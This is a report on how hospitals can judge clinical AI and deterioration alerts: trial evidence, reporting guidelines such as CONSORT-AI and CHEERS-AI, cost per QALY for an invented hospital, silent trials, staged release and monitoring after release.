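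After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the estimate changed direction, to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Adjustment mattered because the share of patients who saw an officer with the tool differed widely between clinics. It was 329 of 353 at one clinic and 90 of 675 at another. The trial's results therefore make a large benefit unlikely but a modest one possible, and individual catches like Njeri's could occur in either case.

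University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that expert reviewers rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly in the AI group. These ratings are weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the records that the experts judged. The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

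Part of the reason may be that officers ignored some of the tool's advice. They followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, although the experts rated about 92% of the 1,000 red alerts they reviewed as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so there may have been less to improve than in an ordinary clinic. Agweyu and colleagues add that patients' outcomes depend on much besides the consultation, and that 14 days may be too short to see some benefits.

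The table compares the main results of the five trials. If the range in the last column includes 1, the result is compatible with no effect.

| Trial | Who or what the researchers randomised | Main outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative effect (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney alerts | Patients | Death, dialysis or worse injury | 20.9% | 21.3% | 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
| ECG alerts | Patients | Death within 90 days | 4.3% | 3.6% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
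| CONCERN | Hospital units | Death in hospital | 0.95% | 0.55% | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| SCREEN | Order in which wards started | Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| AI Consult | Clinical officers | Treatment failure | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |

### What reviews of trials have found

Early trials of medical AI were mostly small and favourable. A scoping review of 84 randomised trials published between 2018 and August 2023 found that 69 had a positive main result. But 46 of the 84 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy, 52 took place at a single centre, and half had 359 patients or fewer. The success rate is probably also inflated because some disappointing trials went unpublished.

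Newer reviews cover more trials, but the evidence is still stronger for better care processes than for better health. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, by Ong, Johnson and Leeson, covers 31 randomised trials up to April 2026. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, which was usually a process measure, and only seven had a low risk of bias. When the reviewers pooled trials of decision support based on medical images, major cardiovascular events such as heart attacks were 26% less common with AI, but they rated the certainty of all their pooled results as low or very low.

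*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten trials with about 100,000 patients. Half tested AI and half tested other computerised decision support. Eight of the ten improved at least one process measure, but only two reported lower mortality.

The evidence from primary care is thinner. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies, all from high-income countries. Only four were experimental, all with a high risk of bias, and only two of the 11 assessed safety. The Kenyan trial therefore adds substantially to this evidence, even though its result was inconclusive.

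### What CONSORT-AI requires

A buyer can use a trial only if the report describes what the researchers tested. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials. It asks researchers to state:

- the tool's intended use and users, and how it fitted into care at the trial sites
- the version of the algorithm
- which patients and which input data were eligible
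- how they obtained the inputs, and what they did when data were poor or missing
- what the tool displayed, what skills its users needed and how the output contributed to decisions
- any analysis of the tool's errors, and whether others can get access to the tool or its code.

The items on inputs matter to the invented hospital because a trial that enrolled only patients with a lactate result would provide little evidence about the 60% without one. The version matters because a vendor may be selling a later one than the trial tested. Munoz and colleagues found that intensive care trials often gave incomplete information about the algorithm version, the origin of the data and how users interacted with the software. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), the report of the CONCERN trial, is a helpful example because its supplement lists where to find each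 item. Like TRIPOD+AI, CONSORT-AI is a guide to reporting and does not measure a study's quality.

### Whether every model needs a randomised trial

The kidney-alert trial is a strong argument for randomising. The ethics boards had waived patients' consent because everyone assumed that an informational alert carried minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues concluded that this assumption was wrong and that hospitals should not introduce even seemingly harmless alerts without robust evidence. In a before-and-after study, the excess deaths at two small hospitals could have passed for ordinary year-to-year variation. The trial also needed no recruiters, because the software enrolled and randomised more than 6,000 patients in under two years.

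One argument against requiring every tool to prove an effect on patients is that the trials would have to be very large. Calculations for the Kenyan trial showed that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and its organisers decided not to extend it. Models also change faster than trials report, so hospitals would always be using old versions if each new one needed its own mortality trial. Patients joined the Kenyan trial between April and July 2025, and by the time the results appeared a year later, developers had replaced GPT-4o with stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues therefore call their findings a benchmark for one moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

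It seems more sensible to match the evidence to what a model can cause staff to do. If a model only sets the order of routine follow-up calls, a silent trial and a before-and-after study with comparison clinics may be enough, because a mistake delays a call and staff can easily correct it. An alert that prompts antibiotics, fluids or a move to intensive care can harm patients directly, so its vendor should have a randomised trial of that kind of alert and response. The vendor could rely on the same trial for an update that flags nearly the same patients and doesn't change the response, but not for one that doubles the number of alerts.

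Very few authorised devices have any trial of patient outcomes, so the invented hospital may find that no vendor can meet this standard. More trials are on the way. For example, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the published plan for a stepped-wedge trial at several hospitals. In the meantime, the hospital could randomise its own rollout of the alert and measure an outcome more common than death.

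Suppose a doctor currently sees 40% of flagged patients within an hour, and the hospital hopes to raise that to 50%. A trial that randomly showed or hid the alert would need about 770 flagged patients, or six months' worth. If the hospital ran the trial for a full year, with 750 patients in each group, it would probably also detect a near doubling of deaths like the one at the two non-teaching hospitals. It could not rule out a rise of one or two percentage points in the death rate, or show that the alert saves seven lives a year. To do either, it would have to pool its data with many other hospitals using the same alert and response.

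## Judging cost-effectiveness

The alerts in the invented hospital might save seven lives a year or none, and the hospital would pay for them either way. The same money could hire more nurses, so the hospital has to compare the cost of the alerts with how much they improve patients' health.

### Cost per QALY

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health, so ten years at a quality of life of 0.8 count as 8 QALYs. NICE prefers to measure quality of life with the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Surveys of the general public determine how much each problem lowers the score.

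The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of each extra QALY:

ICER = (cost with the model − cost without it) / (QALYs with the model − QALYs without it)

The payer compares this ratio with a threshold, the most it is willing to pay for a QALY. Budget impact is the total change in the payer's spending and does not measure health. A product can be good value per QALY and still cost more than a hospital can afford this year.

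For many years, NICE's standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a medicine's cost per QALY should normally be below the lower figure, and that NICE also considers factors such as uncertainty and innovation when the cost is between the two. On 1 April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000, but only for technology appraisals, which mainly assess medicines. NICE has proposed using the new range for all its guidance and is waiting for the government to decide. A deterioration alert would probably go through NICE's separate HealthTech programme, which still uses the old range.

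The rise is controversial because economists estimate that the NHS already produces an extra QALY for about £13,000 at the margin, so paying £30,000 for one may displace more health than it buys. The government replies, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), that the threshold is a matter of public policy for ministers to settle.

### The invented model

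The model costs £280,000 a year: £150,000 for the licence, £100,000 for integration and upkeep, and £30,000 for the 500 hours staff spend on alerts. It correctly flags 300 deteriorating patients. Suppose each death averted is worth 8 QALYs.

| | 3 in 100 true alerts avert a death | 3 in 1,000 true alerts avert a death |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted a year | 9 | 0.9 |
| QALYs gained | 72 | 7.2 |
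| Cost per QALY | £3,900 | £38,900 |
| Cost per QALY if the model found all 500 cases | £2,300 | £23,300 |

The first ratio is far below both of NICE's ranges and the second is above both, so the change in April makes no difference. The model is equally accurate in both columns, but the cost per QALY differs tenfold because the effect on patients differs. Even perfect sensitivity would lower the cost per QALY by only two-fifths.

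At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, the alert must gain 14 QALYs a year to justify its cost, which means averting just under two deaths. At £30,000 per QALY, it must avert slightly more than one death a year. A one-year trial in this hospital could not detect a difference that small, so the hospital cannot tell from its own figures whether the alert is worth buying.

The figure of 8 QALYs is uncertain too. Many patients who deteriorate in hospital are old or have other serious illnesses, and if an averted death were worth only 4 QALYs, both ratios would double.

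The table also compares the model with no alert, but this hospital already has a simple rule based on vital signs, which finds 220 of the 500 cases. If true alerts from either system do equal good, the model adds only 80 true cases. It adds £260,000 in costs, after subtracting the roughly £20,000 of staff time already spent on the rule's alerts. Even if 3 in 100 true alerts avert a death, the cost per QALY is then about £13,500 instead of £3,900. A vendor that compares its product with no alert therefore makes it look more cost-effective. Accuracy matters more when the model is compared with the existing rule, because the hospital is then paying only for the extra cases.

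### Costs that vendors leave out

A vendor's figures may include little beyond the licence. The next table lists the other costs, with invented amounts for the hospital.

| Cost | Yearly amount | Already in the £280,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Integration with the records system, monitoring and updates | £100,000 | Yes |
| Staff time, of which £24,000 goes on false alerts | £30,000 | Yes |
| Blood tests after false alerts (1,200 at £25) | £30,000 | No |
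| Local validation, spread over the contract | £20,000 | No |
| Extra intensive care (20 patients for three days at £2,000 a day) | £120,000 | No |

The full cost is £450,000. If 3 in 100 true alerts avert a death, counting the full cost instead of the licence alone makes little difference, because the cost per QALY rises only to about £6,300. If 3 in 1,000 do, the licence alone costs £20,800 per QALY, which looks close to acceptable, but the full cost is £62,500 per QALY.

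The cost of staff time can also grow after the purchase. If alerts repeat every six hours and their number doubles to 3,000, the time spent on them costs £60,000. Some of the extra intensive care may save lives, but its cost should still be counted.

### What published evaluations find

Most published economic evaluations of clinical AI are favourable. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 48 published by November 2023. Of the 46 main results expressed in cost per QALY, 26 showed AI saving money and another 15 showed it to be cost-effective. The median health gain was small, at 0.006 QALYs per person, or about two days in full health.

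These results rest largely on assumptions about what happens after the prediction. Zhang and colleagues split the studies into 50 datasets. Of these, 40 accounted for the AI's accuracy, only six accounted for whether clinicians followed its advice, and just 16 gave a detailed breakdown of the AI's cost. Estimated value was also significantly lower, by $665 per person, when researchers compared AI with the best alternative instead of standard care.

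The review's figures do not establish that commercial funding biased the results, although it raises that possibility. Company-funded studies reported $248 more value per person, with a range from $972 less to $1,469 more. The review's finding that more expensive AI tools gave better value also needs caution, because one expensive genetic test with exceptionally good results may have strongly influenced it.

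*Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) found a similar pattern in 19 studies. Most were favourable, but only four included indirect costs, and many had little information on infrastructure spending. A 2026 review, *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults*, also found mostly positive results, but these often depended on modelling assumptions, expert opinion or limited data from real use.

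CHEERS-AI, a reporting guideline, should make economic evaluations of AI tools easier to check. It adds AI-specific items to CHEERS 2022, the standard 28-item checklist for economic evaluations. In *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards For Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*, Avsar, Elvidge and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier evaluations often included too little detail about the algorithm and its development. They invited 119 experts to a three-round survey to choose the items. Uptake is hard to judge so far. None of the 18 evaluations in *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* mentioned CHEERS-AI, but most predated it.

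### A sepsis alert that seemed to save money

Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis*, report a five-year return of 528% from an alert they had developed themselves, used in a 450-bed hospital in Palma, Spain. The alert cost €200,000 to install and €100,000 a year to maintain. Despite the paper's title, the study was retrospective. It compared 6,168 patients with sepsis before the alert with 1,871 afterwards and excluded the pandemic period.

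The average cost of an admission fell from €26,517 to €24,630, and the share of patients who went to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%. The projected return assumes that the alert caused the savings, which is doubtful because costs had already been falling by €129 a quarter. By a rough calculation, if that trend had continued, the average cost would have fallen by about €3,700 between the two periods, roughly twice the actual fall. The pandemic may have broken the trend, so the smaller fall does not show that the alert failed.

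Adjusting for patients' characteristics and time raised the estimated saving from 7% to 26%. This seems to be because costs rise by 4.7% a year in the adjusted model, although in the paper's other analysis they were falling before the alert was introduced. The projection also multiplies the savings by the alert's "accuracy" of 0.85, which makes little sense because the observed average already includes the patients whom the alert missed.

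Giglio and colleagues priced each day in hospital at the public payer's average rate, and describe the result as the long-term value of freed capacity, not immediate cash. They acknowledge that they did not measure deaths and so cannot calculate a cost per QALY.

### A risk model that raised costs

A randomised trial in Wales had the opposite result. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) tested PRISM, software that uses 37 variables to predict a patient's chance of an emergency admission in the next year. Thirty-two general practices received the software in random order. Family doctors were meant to use it to find high-risk patients and help them stay out of hospital.

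Among 230,099 patients, emergency admissions rose by 1%, time in hospital by 3% and outpatient visits by 5%. NHS costs rose by £76 per patient a year, with a range of £46 to £106. In a survey, physical health scores were better, but the overall quality-of-life score used to calculate QALYs did not improve. Because costs rose without a clear health gain, a cost-per-QALY ratio would not be useful.

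The software probably did not cause the whole increase. An extra £76 per patient comes to about £17 million a year across all the patients, yet staff logged in only 260 times during the trial. Most of the extra cost came from the 80% of patients at lowest risk, whom the doctors were not supposed to target. Printed lists may have spread the software's influence, but the adjustment for changes over time could also have left some error. The unadjusted difference in cost was only £13. Even so, the trial does not support the claim that predicting admissions saves money.

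The two studies differ in setting, purpose and design, so they do not show that hospital alerts save money while primary care models waste it. The Welsh trial has the stronger design, so it deserves more weight on the general question of whether good predictions lead to savings.

### Cash, time and who gains

Vendors often count freed staff time as a cash saving. York Health Economics Consortium's *Does saving healthcare professionals’ time really save money?* (2026) gives the example of a £25,000 product that frees 1,500 hours of nursing time. At £50 an hour, that time is worth £75,000, so the product appears to save £50,000. But the hospital still pays the nurses for those hours. If they cannot use any of the freed time productively, the hospital is £25,000 worse off. To break even, it needs them to use about a third of that time productively.

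The value of saved time also depends on how it is spread. Saving each nurse two minutes a day may ease the work a little, but it doesn't free enough time to run an extra clinic. Similarly, if earlier treatment shortens some stays in the invented hospital, the hospital saves cash only if it closes beds or hires fewer temporary staff. Otherwise another patient takes the bed, which may be very worthwhile but doesn't free money to pay the vendor.

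A hospital's return can therefore differ from society's. Net monetary benefit puts health and cost on one scale by multiplying the QALYs gained by the threshold and subtracting the cost. If the alerts gain 72 QALYs, their net monetary benefit at £20,000 per QALY is £1,160,000 a year. If they gain 7.2, it is −£136,000. The hospital's accounts would show the same spending in both cases, about £250,000 plus staff time, because patients and their families receive the extra years of life. A wider analysis could also count a survivor's return to work or the care that relatives provide. The hospital should ask whose costs and benefits a vendor has included before comparing the result with its own budget.

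### Whether more research is worth its cost

A hospital that is unsure of a model's effect can buy the model, refuse it or wait for better evidence. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much that evidence is worth by comparing the expected result of deciding now with the expected result of deciding after learning the true effect.

If the hospital thinks the large effect (72 QALYs) and the small one (7.2 QALYs) are equally likely, buying now has an expected net monetary benefit of £512,000 a year (half of £1,160,000 minus half of £136,000). If the hospital knew which effect was real, it would buy only when the effect was large, for an expected £580,000 a year. Perfect information is worth the difference, £68,000 a year. The next table repeats this calculation for other beliefs, including a 20% chance that the alerts cause three extra deaths a year, a loss of 24 QALYs.

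| What the hospital believes | Expected benefit of buying now | Expected benefit if it knew the truth | Most that research could be worth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect 50%, small effect 50% | £512,000 | £580,000 | £68,000 |
| Large effect 10%, small effect 90% | −£6,400, so refuse | £116,000 | £116,000 |
| Large effect 40%, small effect 40%, harm 20% | £257,600 | £464,000 | £206,400 |

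Research is worth more when the adoption decision is close or when the algorithm could cause harm. The excess deaths at two hospitals in the kidney-alert trial are a reason to include harm in the analysis. A real trial is worth less than these figures because it takes time and leaves some uncertainty.

A trial would need about 47,000 flagged patients to reliably detect nine fewer deaths a year, or 11 hospitals of this size for three years. A single hospital has little reason to pay for that, but there is a case for public funding or a shared trial. If 100 similar hospitals were considering the alert, perfect information would be worth £6.8 million a year to them together, even in the first row of the table.

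NICE has a process for products at this stage. It used to be called early value assessment, and NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* sets out its current form. A committee asks whether the product could plausibly meet an unmet need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks of using it early. It then makes one of three recommendations:

- **Use while further evidence is generated.** The NHS can pay from its core budget, provided that the planned research is under way.
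- **More research is needed.** Only company, research or other non-core money can pay for use.
- **Should not be used.** The product will not meet the need or offer value for money.

For the first recommendation, the committee lists the evidence gaps that matter most to a later decision and that research can normally fill within three years. It also wants more confidence in the product's value if early use involves large costs that the NHS could not recover. Integration is one such cost for the invented alert. The vendor could reduce the risk by charging monthly or by refunding part of the fee if the hospital stops using the alert.

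### How payment rules affect adoption

Payments can lead practices to use a model before anyone knows whether it works. During the Welsh trial, practices received money for identifying and managing high-risk patients, and interviews showed that most printed PRISM's lists mainly for this purpose. Snooks and colleagues also describe an English scheme that committed £480 million to similar work over 2014–2017. More than 95% of practices took part, most of them using risk prediction tools, but a planned national evaluation never happened.

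Whether an alert benefits a hospital financially also depends on how the hospital is paid. A hospital that receives a fixed sum per admission keeps the savings if an alert shortens a stay. One that is paid by the day loses income, so it might refuse an alert that saves its payer money.

National programmes can tie payment more closely to evidence. Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026) describes a joint effort by NICE, the NHS, the government and the MHRA. The programme's topics include AI that highlights suspicious areas in pathology images. Ministers have also referred AI for reading chest X-rays to NICE, subject to further evidence. When hospitals buy technology themselves, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Value based procurement for medical technology* (2026) gives NHS buyers a standard way to assess value beyond price.

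## The hospital's decision, staged release and monitoring

Some of the invented hospital's test results are good, some are poor and some are missing. The hospital has to use them to decide whether to adopt the model, and then keep checking any model it adopts, because one that works at first may stop working within a year.

### An owner, pass marks and stages

The hospital should name one owner who can stop the alerts without calling a meeting, such as the head of the rapid response service, with a deputy for nights. Several reviewers may catch more faults than one, but each may assume that another is monitoring the alerts. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of American hospitals with predictive AI held more than one party accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter held four.

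The owner writes down the pass marks before testing starts, and someone who did not champion the purchase should agree to them. The model then moves through five stages, and a failure stops it from advancing:

1. **Stored records.** The hospital tests accuracy and deliberately introduces data faults.
2. **Silent trial.** For six months the software runs on live data from every ward, but clinicians do not see its output.
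3. **One unit.** A few wards, which take a fifth of admissions, use the alerts for three months.
4. **Wider release.** For a year the software randomly shows or hides the alert for each flagged patient, so that the release is also a trial.
5. **Routine use.** Every ward has the alerts, and the owner monitors them.

Before any nurse sees an alert, the hospital should also write down the conditions for switching the system off. An alert attached to the wrong patient, for example, should stop the system at once. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a sensible procedure for less urgent problems. When a model breaches a limit, it goes back to silent mode for retesting, and the hospital withdraws it if the problem remains. Wards need to know when the alerts are off, and the old rule based on vital signs has to be ready to take over.

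### What a silent trial can find

A silent trial tests the model on the data it will receive in use. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 on new patients, and it classed every new patient's kidney as obstructed.

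The new patients were younger, and the obstructed kidneys were more often on the right. Adding age and kidney side to the model barely helped, raising the AUROC to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The developers had trained the model on JPEG images, and the new images were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. A retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

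No clinician had seen the faulty predictions, so they could not have affected anyone's care. In the second trial, the model detected all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity for girls could be as low as 54%.

Six months is a reasonable trial length for the invented hospital, which would see about 250 deteriorating patients in that time. If the pass mark is a sensitivity of 55%, a model with a true sensitivity of 60% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 50% would pass about 6% of the time. In a three-month trial, the weaker model would pass about 13% of the time.

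A silent phase can also help with practical decisions. In an NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team used results from the silent phase to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety documents. A vendor's claim to have run a silent trial may not mean much by itself, however. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for them, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says methods and measures vary hugely. The hospital should ask how long the trial lasted, which patients it covered and whether any clinician could see the output.

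### The acceptance table

Suppose the hypothetical hospital has finished its silent trial and must decide whether to release the alert to the first wards. During the six-month trial, 250 of 5,000 patients deteriorated. The model flagged 760 patients, 147 of whom deteriorated.

| Criterion | Pass mark | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Covers this use | Clearance for adult wards | Pass |
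| Checkable output | 13 of 15 nurses spot a faulty reading behind an alert | 14 of 15 | Pass |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity of at least 55%, no more than 900 alerts | 59%, 760 alerts | Pass |
| Missing lactate | Sensitivity of at least 40% in untested patients | 24 of 50 (48%) | Pass, but the margin of error is 14 points |
| Lost data | Software warns staff within an hour | Testers cut the laboratory feed for a day and no warning appeared | **Fail: no release** |
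| Workflow | 13 of 15 response nurses take the agreed next step in a test | 13 of 15 | Pass |
| Usefulness | Net benefit at least 2 per 1,000 above the current rule | 15.8, against 13.3 | Pass |
| Patient groups | Net benefit above zero in each | −5.6 per 1,000 in surgical patients | Fail: leave them out until recalibrated |
| Effect on patients | A randomised trial of a similar alert and response, or a randomised release | No trial, but the vendor accepts a randomised release | Conditional |
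| Cost | Below £20,000 per QALY, or a right to cancel | £3,900 to £38,900, with a monthly contract | Conditional |

The lost-data failure should block release however many other tests the model passes, because its alerts can stop without anyone knowing.

The vendor may be able to fix this failure easily by adding a warning, and the hospital could then repeat the test. The surgical result, unlike this failure, need not block a small release, because the hospital can leave those patients out and still help the others. Uncertainty about cost need not block it either, if the hospital can cancel the contract.

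### Two frameworks a hospital can borrow

Stanford Health Care uses an assessment called FURM, for Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes its three stages. The first examines the problem, likely finances and ethical concerns, and uses the APLUS program to simulate how useful the model would be with the available staff. The second plans the installation and names owners for the clinical service, the budget and the software. The third plans a silent release, then a "loud" one in which staff act on the output, and specifies how the hospital will monitor, update or retire the model.

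Two of the first six proposals moved towards use, one to screen for narrowed leg arteries and the other to improve documentation and billing codes. Leaders turned down a tool for spotting heart attacks because it would affect only about 150 patients a year. A plan to prevent emergency visits by cancer patients needed full-time nurses, which made it too expensive for about 700 patients. A sepsis model needed outside funding.

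These decisions depended heavily on cost and patient numbers, which is understandable because Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single model. But a hospital that copied this approach could favour tools that bring in money over ones that greatly help a few patients. Stanford's ethics reviewers warned that the documentation tool might raise patients' bills. Callahan and colleagues do not report what happened to patients after release, so their paper cannot show that FURM leads to better choices than a simpler process. Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI* says that every new AI tool now goes through FURM.

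The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has published broader guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that works with health systems and technology companies. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, safety reports, bias and training. It advises hospitals to ask whether a vendor will validate its tool on a sample that represents local patients. It also advises them to check a tool more often if it drives clinical decisions than if it is administrative, and to report safety problems confidentially to an independent body.

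The guidance sets no numerical pass marks, so the invented hospital would still have to choose its own. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on this work (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, was the first to earn it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certificate does not cover individual products. A certified hospital has a process for judging models but may still use a poor one.

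### How many hospitals test their models

A 2025 study by Paige Nong and co-workers used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, 61% tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias. Local testing was more common among hospitals that built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

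Chang and colleagues used the same survey and its 2024 successor. Their results show how much the answer depends on what counts as testing:

| Hospitals with predictive AI that, using local data, | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |
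| monitored all or most models after release | not asked | 58% |
| monitored at least a few after release | not asked | 79% |

The trend is encouraging, but about half of the invited hospitals did not respond, and one person answered for each hospital that did. The survey also did not check how good the tests were. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, but it does not report local testing.

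UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports a survey by the hospital group and KLAS Research in which 92% of respondents evaluated AI tools from outside companies before using them. This finding contradicts the headline of Yesil Science's *Hospitals Adopt AI Without Testing It First* (August 2026), although the article's figures match the survey. The article says that more than 90% of health systems use AI from outside companies and that fewer than half have the infrastructure to test it. In the survey, the infrastructure figure is the 44% of respondents with a dedicated platform or environment for testing.

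The survey also covered only 25 executives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, so 44% means 11 people. Some of their organisations ran formal test cases, while others ran only limited pilots. The tools were most often for writing clinical notes, so the results are weak evidence about deterioration alerts. UPMC also has an interest in the subject, because it promotes its own testing platform alongside the report. The survey does suggest that the quality of testing varies widely, which is a concern even though the headline is wrong.

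### Hospitals too small to test alone

Hospitals differ more than the national averages show. According to Chang and colleagues, 76% of hospitals in larger systems tested all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Stanford's data science team can complete one FURM assessment stage a month with help from ethicists and financial analysts, but a rural hospital may have no staff to spare for this work.

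Extra staff would not fully solve the problem, because small hospitals also have too few patients. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and the same 5% deterioration rate would see about 25 cases in a six-month silent trial. The margin of error on a sensitivity of 60% would be 19 percentage points, and the hospital would need five years to collect 250 cases.

One proposal is a national network of assurance laboratories that would test models for many hospitals. About 85% of small hospitals with predictive AI use models from the company that supplies their records software, so one good test of a widely used model could serve hundreds of hospitals.

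A hospital has good reasons not to rely on a laboratory alone. A laboratory would have missed the file-format problem in Toronto unless it had tested that hospital's own images. It cannot tell whether a nurse will answer the phone, and a threshold that suits its patients may not suit a rural hospital's. Conflicts of interest are also possible, because Callahan and colleagues plan to offer their services to the proposed network and large academic centres often develop models themselves. If testing is expensive, it could also keep out small companies.

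Sharing part of the work seems best. A laboratory, or a group of ten small hospitals running the same silent trial, could measure accuracy on enough patients. Each hospital would check its own data feed, compare its alert numbers with the group's and rehearse the response. The group would also have to publish results for each site. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals use existing quality and safety teams, and say that vendors can supply some of the monitoring. The hospital should still set the limits itself, because a vendor has a reason to make them lenient.

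### What to watch after release

A model's performance can drift after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists causes such as changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment or how staff collect data. It says clinicians often check average performance by hand, and only occasionally. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that slow declines are especially easy to miss without continuous monitoring.

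The invented hospital could start with these limits, most of which allow for ordinary chance variation:

| Measure | How often | Expected | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gaps | Continuously, with a monthly summary | 60% of patients have no lactate | The laboratory feed stops for an hour, or the monthly share leaves 55–65% |
| Alert volume | Daily and weekly | 29 a week | Fewer than 13 or more than 45 in a week, or two days with none |
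| Response | Monthly | Staff answer 80% of alerts | They answer fewer than 70% |
| Calibration | Quarterly | 125 deteriorations if the model predicts 125 | Fewer than 103 or more than 147 |
| Results by patient group | Yearly | Net benefit above zero in each group | It falls below zero in any group |

The hospital gets only about 11 first lactate results a day, and an hour without one is normal, so the software has to monitor the whole laboratory feed, which carries many more results. Chance alone will produce about six days a year without an alert, but it will produce two such days in a row only about once in ten years.

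The owner should count overrides, but also read a sample of the dismissed alerts and check what happened to those patients. If nurses on one ward dismiss far more alerts than nurses elsewhere, the ward may have a faulty monitor, or its patients may have high heart rates for a harmless reason.

These limits come from arithmetic, and no trial has shown that they protect patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

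### Why a model that works can seem to fail

Once staff act on the alerts, the accuracy figures reflect their response as well as the model's performance. If a nurse answers a correct alert and timely treatment keeps the patient from deteriorating, the alert counts as false.

The next table compares a year without any response to the alerts with two possible years after release. In one, the response prevents 100 deteriorations. In the other, it prevents none and the model has become less accurate.

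| | No response | Alerts prevent 100 | Model has drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorate | 300 | 200 | 250 |
| Flagged, do not deteriorate | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,250 |
| Not flagged, deteriorate | 200 | 200 | 250 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| PPV | 20% | 13% | 17% |

Sensitivity is the same in the last two columns, and PPV is lower for the model that is helping patients. A hospital that automatically switched off any model below 55% would lose a useful alert but keep a useless one whose model stayed at 60%.

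The number of missed patients helps tell the two cases apart. The alerts do not directly affect patients the model never flags, so that number stays at 200 if the alerts work and rises to 250 if the model has drifted. It can mislead if the hospital starts admitting sicker patients or improves its care in other ways.

A firmer method is to keep hiding a random 10% of alerts, which would leave about 150 flagged patients a year in usual care. Their deterioration rate shows whether the model still predicts well, and comparing it with the rate among the other flagged patients shows whether responding to alerts helps. Hiding alerts is defensible while nobody knows whether they help, but it becomes hard to justify once a trial has shown that they save lives.

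Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the test of the updated Epic model, an alert could prompt the orders that helped to define a case of sepsis. The hospital should therefore choose an outcome that staff cannot trigger by responding to the alert.

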